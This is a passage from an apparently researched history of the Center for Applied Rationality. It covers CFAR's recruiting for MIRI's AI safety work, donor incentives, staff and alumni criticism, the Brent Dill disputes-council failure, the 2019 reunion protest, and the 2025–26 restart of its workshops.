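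MIRI also used AIRCS to assess people who had already applied for jobs. One of them was the logician Arthur Milchior, who wrote the post that Kmett was answering. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) links to the post. Milchior had applied to MIRI in 2019 after seeing a Facebook post by its recruiter, Buck Shlegeris, that encouraged software engineers in effective altruism to apply. He told his interviewer he wasn't convinced MIRI's work was important. He still went through an online quiz, two hour-long calls and a paid two-day programming task, and MIRI invited him to AIRCS before deciding whether to offer him an internship.

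In *AIRCS Workshop*, Milchior says the combination of workshop and job interview was extremely awkward. Instructors asked participants to practise CFAR's techniques on a personal problem. One of his biggest problems was that he needed a salary, but the people helping him might also have a say in whether he got one. He felt the same difficulty in "circling", a group exercise in which people talk about what they are feeling. MIRI turned him down half a week after the workshop.

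Shlegeris replied that the workshop had indeed made the difference. He had suspected that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit right away, but thought he was talented enough to be worth the risk. He disputed some of Milchior's account, including the description of circling, but agreed that the situation was awkward. Salamon added that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI and that she hoped participants would pursue various careers in AI safety. Milchior said he was glad he had gone and did not want the post to read as a complaint.

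His experience also shows why the number of hires from AIRCS is hard to interpret. If MIRI had made him an offer, he would have counted as a hire from AIRCS, even though he had applied before he attended. The workshop would have helped MIRI choose him, but he was already interested in working there.

### Open Philanthropy's survey

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, the source of the cost-effectiveness estimates that Habryka reproduced, provides evidence from outside CFAR. Rose and Claire Zabel invited 242 people to take part, and 217 did, in return for a $200 payment or donation. Open Philanthropy and its advisers chose people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable for the long-term future. Many worked or planned to work on AI risk, but others were interested in biosecurity or in building the effective altruist community, so the results are not specific to alignment researchers.

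Near the start, people listed the four factors that had most increased their positive impact, without seeing any suggestions. Fewer than 8% named CFAR, but it still placed fourth in the unweighted ranking because the answers were so varied. Some people listed medical school or a supportive family.

Later questions covered 34 named organisations, written works and discussion groups. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose combined the different measures and placed CFAR in a "second tier" with OpenAI and LessWrong. All three scored near the top on some measures and much lower on others. The Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Yudkowsky's writings were among those that did well more consistently.

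CFAR's score depends partly on how much credit it gets for AIRCS and MSFP. Open Philanthropy split the credit equally between CFAR and MIRI, as Salamon had recommended. It also found that people were more likely to report negative feelings about rationalist organisations and writings, or to say these had hindered them, though there were exceptions. It did not publish separate results on this for CFAR.

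The survey went to people who were doing well in this kind of work, so it mostly captured success stories and would have missed almost anyone whom CFAR had put off completely. Rose thinks most of the influences people described happened between 2015 and 2018, a period that includes several summer fellows programmes but only the beginning of AIRCS.

### What a recruit to MIRI was worth

Even if CFAR caused someone to join MIRI, the benefit depends on how useful MIRI's research was. When Open Philanthropy decided to fund CFAR in 2016, it guessed that finding more researchers for MIRI might be quite valuable. By the time it published its reasons, it had evaluated MIRI and had a "substantially lower estimate" of that value, though it was still quite unsure. It also thought the field needed more people with experience in AI or machine learning, and worried that CFAR might mainly attract people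 without it.

In 2019, CFAR acknowledged that its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI, and said that anyone who thought little of MIRI's research should also lower their estimate of CFAR's impact. Outsiders had trouble judging that research because MIRI kept most of it private. In MIRI's 2019 fundraising post, Soares reported steady progress, though slower than he had expected. MIRI later ended the research programmes it had used AIRCS to recruit for.

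## The case that recruiting for AI safety harmed CFAR and its community

The programmes that found researchers for MIRI may have made CFAR worse at the rest of its work. Some of its supporters warned of this in December 2016, when Salamon announced that CFAR would focus on AI safety. By 2025 she agreed with much of the criticism.

### The 2016 change of focus

In *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) argued that AI safety was held back more by poor "collective epistemology", or how well people reason together, than by a shortage of people willing to say it mattered. Making AI safe is a research problem, and she thought nobody yet had opinions that others could copy to solve it. Persuading more people to repeat MIRI's views would therefore achieve little, but helping the right people think better might produce new ideas.

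CFAR would concentrate on AI researchers who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to work out how good thinking works. Salamon said it would teach them general skills and not its own opinions about AI. She called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, a measure of how accurate someone's predictions are. (One reader pointed out that a lower Brier score is better, so nobody should want to boost theirs.)

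A commenter called orthonormal worried that CFAR would stop teaching the general public and hoped someone else would take over if it did. Salamon replied that the open workshops would continue "at least for now", with less direct focus but probably about as much development time, because she wanted a varied rationality community to exist and CFAR needed the fees. CFAR kept to this at first, running eight main workshops in 2017, up from four in 2015, according to Timelines Wiki. But by the end of 2019, AIRCS and MSFP accounted for about half of CFAR's workshop output.

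Other critics agreed that AI safety was extremely important but wanted CFAR to stay neutral between causes, because an open commitment to AI might put off the varied guests it needed. Salamon answered them nine days later in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (2016). The most developed objection appeared in the comments on that post, from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended a 2011 minicamp.

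The lawyer argued that if CFAR's staff worked and socialised almost entirely with people who prioritised AI risk, they would be strongly tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported that priority. They would also miss what people with other kinds of minds could teach them. And AI safety would give them very little feedback, because only experts can judge whether AI has got safer (unlike, say, whether the world has got warmer), and CFAR was proposing to train those experts. The lawyer was happy for CFAR to run some workshops for AI researchers, but did not want this to become its mission, and expected to stop donating. Another donor had already stopped.

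One reply was that openly committing to a cause has benefits, because when everyone in a group knows that the others are dedicated to AI safety, they can make plans that rely on each other. Salamon's post also required CFAR to give students the information they would want, even if CFAR thought some of it misleading, and to do nothing "that would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known". An instructor should be able to tell a guest exactly why they were doing something without making it less effective.

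In a footnote, Salamon admitted that she thought she had already misled two of her three co-founders, through poor planning and not on purpose. Valentine Smith and Julia Galef had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral rationality organisation, which CFAR no longer claimed to be. Galef started a spin-off called Convergence, which Salamon said would have no opinions on AI.

### What Salamon now thinks went wrong

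Nine years later, in CFAR's main fundraising post of December 2025, Salamon wrote that during the old workshops she was "scared about AI risk, all the time". She tried to put this aside and take an interest in the people in front of her, but she was also there to make progress on AI.

As a result, she was most interested in guests with the mathematical or programming ability to do AI safety work, especially those who already thought somewhat as MIRI did. She also favoured people who might donate, organise alumni or spread the culture. She was too tired to care much about people who were good at making things or had unfamiliar ways of doing research, though they might have broadened CFAR's outlook.

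Other staff and community leaders judged people in similar ways, and alumni picked this up. Salamon thinks this narrowed their culture and turned it into something like a school of thought. She says the blog readers and meetup-goers of 2007 to 2011 had never been one.

Salamon also now thinks instructors presented themselves as having more authority than they deserved. Many guests came wanting CFAR to make them more rational so they could be better effective altruists, and some of the staff wanted them there for the same reason. Salamon worries that guests who spent days trying strange things with their own minds, because an instructor said it would somehow help with AI risk, were practising deference and might later defer to someone running a cult, adding, "I speak from experience."

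CFAR was also bad at hearing criticism. Salamon used to claim that it was run in the best or most rational way. So whenever someone publicly suggested an improvement, she felt she had to adopt it, refute it or prevent further suggestions, for example by withholding information about how CFAR worked. She panicked when public discussions cast doubt on CFAR, because she expected many of her staff to lose morale.

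Those staff often worked more than 60 hours a week. Salamon compares them to a touring band, exhausted by intense, emotionally exposed work but obliged to keep performing. Some of them used CFAR's techniques to push colleagues to work harder, which now seems unwholesome to her. In the comments on CFAR's September 2025 announcement, she says she harmed some people by trying to reason with parts of their minds that weren't ready for outside pressure. These were often people who felt their lives wouldn't matter unless they kept working at CFAR, MIRI or somewhere similar, and who therefore stayed in jobs most people would have left. Most of those harmed were not ordinary workshop guests.

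Salamon describes a distortion mainly in how staff treated people, which is a different harm from the one the lawyer had predicted. She does not say that CFAR came to teach only the techniques that favoured AI safety, and the new workshops are still about two-thirds classic material. The treatment does seem to break her own 2016 standard, since a guest who learned that staff found them dull because they were no use to AI safety would probably have enjoyed the workshop less. She has also adopted something close to the lawyer's point about feedback, and now wants CFAR to avoid large sacrifices whose benefits nobody can check.

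Salamon was in charge for much of this time and has little to gain from admitting that she treated guests this way, so her account deserves a lot of weight. But it is one person's memory, and she wrote it after changing her mind in 2020, in a post asking people to fund a reformed CFAR. A former instructor named Leah gives it some support in the comments, recalling that some of her colleagues clearly worked at CFAR because they thought it was their best way to reduce existential risk. She had joined for other reasons and told people she taught "defensive driving for your brain".

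### What the donors were paying for

Salamon says in CFAR's post that a large majority of its donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people worried about AI. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI, or to a lesser extent for other AI safety projects, or because they thought CFAR would help with AI risk in some other way. By June 2022, Open Philanthropy had given CFAR more than $3.5 million, including grants for its school programmes, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $1.6 million.

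CFAR's reliance on donors gave it an incentive to focus on recruiting. It could report a participant who went on to work at MIRI as a success, while a nurse who learned to plan her week better gave donors no new reason to contribute, even if she had paid her fee and was satisfied with the workshop. Open Philanthropy strengthened this incentive when it made renewal of its first grant depend partly on evidence that alumni had changed their plans.

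Salamon was interested in AI from the start, so the donors probably did not create CFAR's interest in it. But if she had decided in 2017 that recruiting for AI safety was bad for the workshops and stopped doing it, she would have had to replace most of CFAR's donations or shrink the organization drastically.

Recruiting could also work against AI safety. One former guest, commenting on CFAR's September announcement, said a workshop ten years earlier had finally got them to study how to contribute to AI capabilities (making AI more powerful). They now thought this was a bad thing to do.

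### Critics and defenders

In October 2021, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an account of her time around MIRI and CFAR. She compared her experience to a former member's description of Leverage Research, another Bay Area group that experimented with psychological techniques, and thought many of the same things had gone wrong. Taylor had a psychotic break in 2017, and she thought an atmosphere of secrecy about research and fear of imminent catastrophe from AI had contributed to it. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a particular circle of friends explained her breakdown better than either organisation did, though he later qualified this. Because Taylor had worked for MIRI, her account is better evidence about MIRI and the people around it than about what happened to guests at CFAR's workshops.

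Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, objected to the restart itself. Replying to CFAR's announcement, he said he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending a workshop. He argued that workshops make people vulnerable, because participants spend days away from home questioning their goals and habits under instructors with higher status. He said he had seen some staff put their own agendas, often undisclosed, ahead of what was good for a guest, and that when they fixed one problem of this kind, they found a new way to cause another. He had raised his concerns by email in June 2022 and got no answer.

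Sabien thought more than 95% of participants had no such problem, but with about 1,900 attendances, several dozen people could still have had it. He also argued that reassurance from satisfied guests proves little, since a practice that harmed only a few people would leave everyone else with good memories. Not all the agendas he had in mind were about AI, so his criticism is only partly about recruitment.

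Salamon denied the charge. She said she had always felt a duty of care towards participants and had generally told people when she hoped to recruit them for AI safety. She admitted to mistakes concerning how groups form beliefs, but distinguished these from failures of honesty or kindness towards individuals. Another commenter pointed out that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased by it.

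Someone who had worked on AIRCS also defended those workshops, saying that the organisers had been open about recruiting and, to the commenter's knowledge, had not exploited or mistreated any participant. But about a quarter of the programme was circling, and staff might spend days in deeply personal conversation with someone, then decide fairly quickly in a meeting that the person wasn't good enough. The staff discussed this tension at the time and, in the commenter's view, mostly handled it well. Arthur Milchior described the same awkwardness as a participant.

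Sabien gave few details, saying that he was constrained in what he could share and didn't want to damage the community. As one reader told him, this makes his accusation very hard to answer. He worked at CFAR for years and overlapped with many of the current staff, so his accusation shouldn't be ignored, but outsiders can't judge how serious the incidents were. A commenter named Tsvi made a milder criticism, closer to Salamon's own. He had found CFAR very helpful, but thought it often damaged people's thinking because it didn't treat newcomers as people who could help write the group's story about itself.

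Two former instructors, Adam Scholl and Renshin (also known as Lauren Lee), publicly welcomed the restart. So did most of the people Salamon heard from, though some old friends and colleagues privately doubted that it was a good idea. One former staff member wrote that CFAR had made them more confident, more practical and more willing to disagree with people. This is compatible with Sabien's account, since he expected most people to do well.

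### The disputes council and the reunion protest

CFAR's worst documented failure had no clear connection with AI. In 2017 it appointed three volunteers, one of them a CFAR employee, to an Alumni Community Disputes Council that would hear complaints and advise on who could attend events. In January 2018 a former partner of Brent Dill told the council that he was abusive. Dill had attended and helped at several CFAR programmes. In April the council advised CFAR's leaders not to ban him, and they agreed. The council's report to them left out the allegations for privacy reasons.

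That September, three public posts accused Dill of abuse, and the council responded with an email that revealed the name of the person who had come to it. CFAR apologised, disbanded the council and banned Dill while it reconsidered the case. In a March 2019 postmortem, CFAR said it found the allegations credible and thought that letting him help at its events had made people more likely to trust him. It also said its leaders should have been suspicious of the council's report, which read largely like "a pro-Brent press release".

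CFAR had let Dill assist at one of its school programmes, ESPR, in 2017. There he invited a student who was a minor to leave early and join him at the Burning Man festival. By the time some staff intervened, the student had decided not to go. CFAR said it knew of no serious harm from Dill's involvement in its programmes but would not be surprised to learn of some.

CFAR blamed itself for spending too little time vetting guests and volunteers, and for lacking procedures that would work even when someone was manipulating its staff. The council had not learned how to investigate abuse properly. None of this involved AI recruitment, but the affair shows that CFAR had taken on responsibility for a social scene it was not equipped to look after. According to Timelines Wiki, CFAR held no fundraiser in 2018 because of the controversy and needed a $150,000 grant the next spring to avoid major cuts.

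On 15 November 2019, four people in Guy Fawkes masks arrived to protest at CFAR's alumni reunion at a camp north of San Francisco. Children nearby were frightened, and police sent SWAT teams, closed miles of road and arrested the four. The reunion resumed the next day. According to Timelines Wiki, the protest followed months of accusations against CFAR's leaders, which Pete Michaud, a former executive director, called untrue.

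The protesters belonged to a group later known as the Zizians. Prosecutors have since charged some of the group's associates with murder. The protest shows that a few people from the same social world had become extremely hostile to CFAR, but it provides very little evidence either way about whether their accusations were true. The fact that violence followed does not show that CFAR's workshops or recruiting caused it.

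### The restart as a test

If recruiting for AI safety damaged the workshops, they should improve without it. Salamon says in CFAR's December post that CFAR no longer aims to recruit people to AI safety or persuade them to support better AI policy. CFAR's website now describes "an arena where rationality geeks can come trade notes" about how their minds work.

All the instructors now work very part-time. Salamon thinks this is healthier, and it also lets them ask whether CFAR should close without risking their whole income and sense of purpose. Yudkowsky had recommended part-time work earlier, but she hadn't believed him. Under her plan for a new alumni community, membership would lapse unless people contributed something.

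CFAR also advises people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to consult their psychiatrist first. Salamon knows of two full manic or psychotic episodes during or soon after a workshop, among about 1,800 attendances. One of the two people had taken cannabis that another participant had brought. She also knows of one episode among people who had been accepted but had not yet attended. She doesn't give the size of that group, so it is impossible to tell whether the workshops raised the risk. One commenter found even occasional cases alarming, because a rationality workshop ought to make people better at telling what is real.

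The first results were encouraging. Salamon felt relaxed around the guests at the November 2025 workshop, and another instructor, Jack Carroll, reported liking them for the first time "instead of feeling at war". Guests enjoyed Questing, whereas earlier exercises like it had left many people feeling hurried or attacked.

These are the organisers' impressions of one small event, and CFAR changed several things at once. Shorter hours, new classes and a calmer Salamon could each have made the workshop friendlier, so its success can't show how much of the old trouble came from AI recruitment. It also wouldn't satisfy Sabien, who distrusts some of the people involved more than the stated aim. CFAR was also considering bringing back Valentine Smith, about seven years after it said he would have no further staff or volunteer role. Salamon had worked comfortably with him at a spin-off for two years,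 and announced the idea in the fundraising post so that donors who objected could decide not to give.

CFAR's new approach does not yet pay for itself. The November workshop lost about $28,400, and CFAR expected to lose around $130,600 on the roughly four workshops it planned for 2026. This is four times the November loss plus about $17,000, presumably for a venue in Austin. In December CFAR had $129,000, enough for about four months, and thought it needed roughly $200,000 in donations to get comfortably through 2026. It could survive for a few years by selling its venue in Bodega Bay, but would much prefer to keep it. If the new approach can't pay for itself, Salamon plans to close CFAR rather than return to the old one.

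Donations to CFAR fell short of its winter target. By mid-June 2026, it had held only one of the roughly four workshops it had planned for the year, in Austin. That month, CFAR's Davis Kingsley and a colleague announced an autumn workshop that they hoped would feel like a small convention for rationality hobbyists. They did not mention AI.
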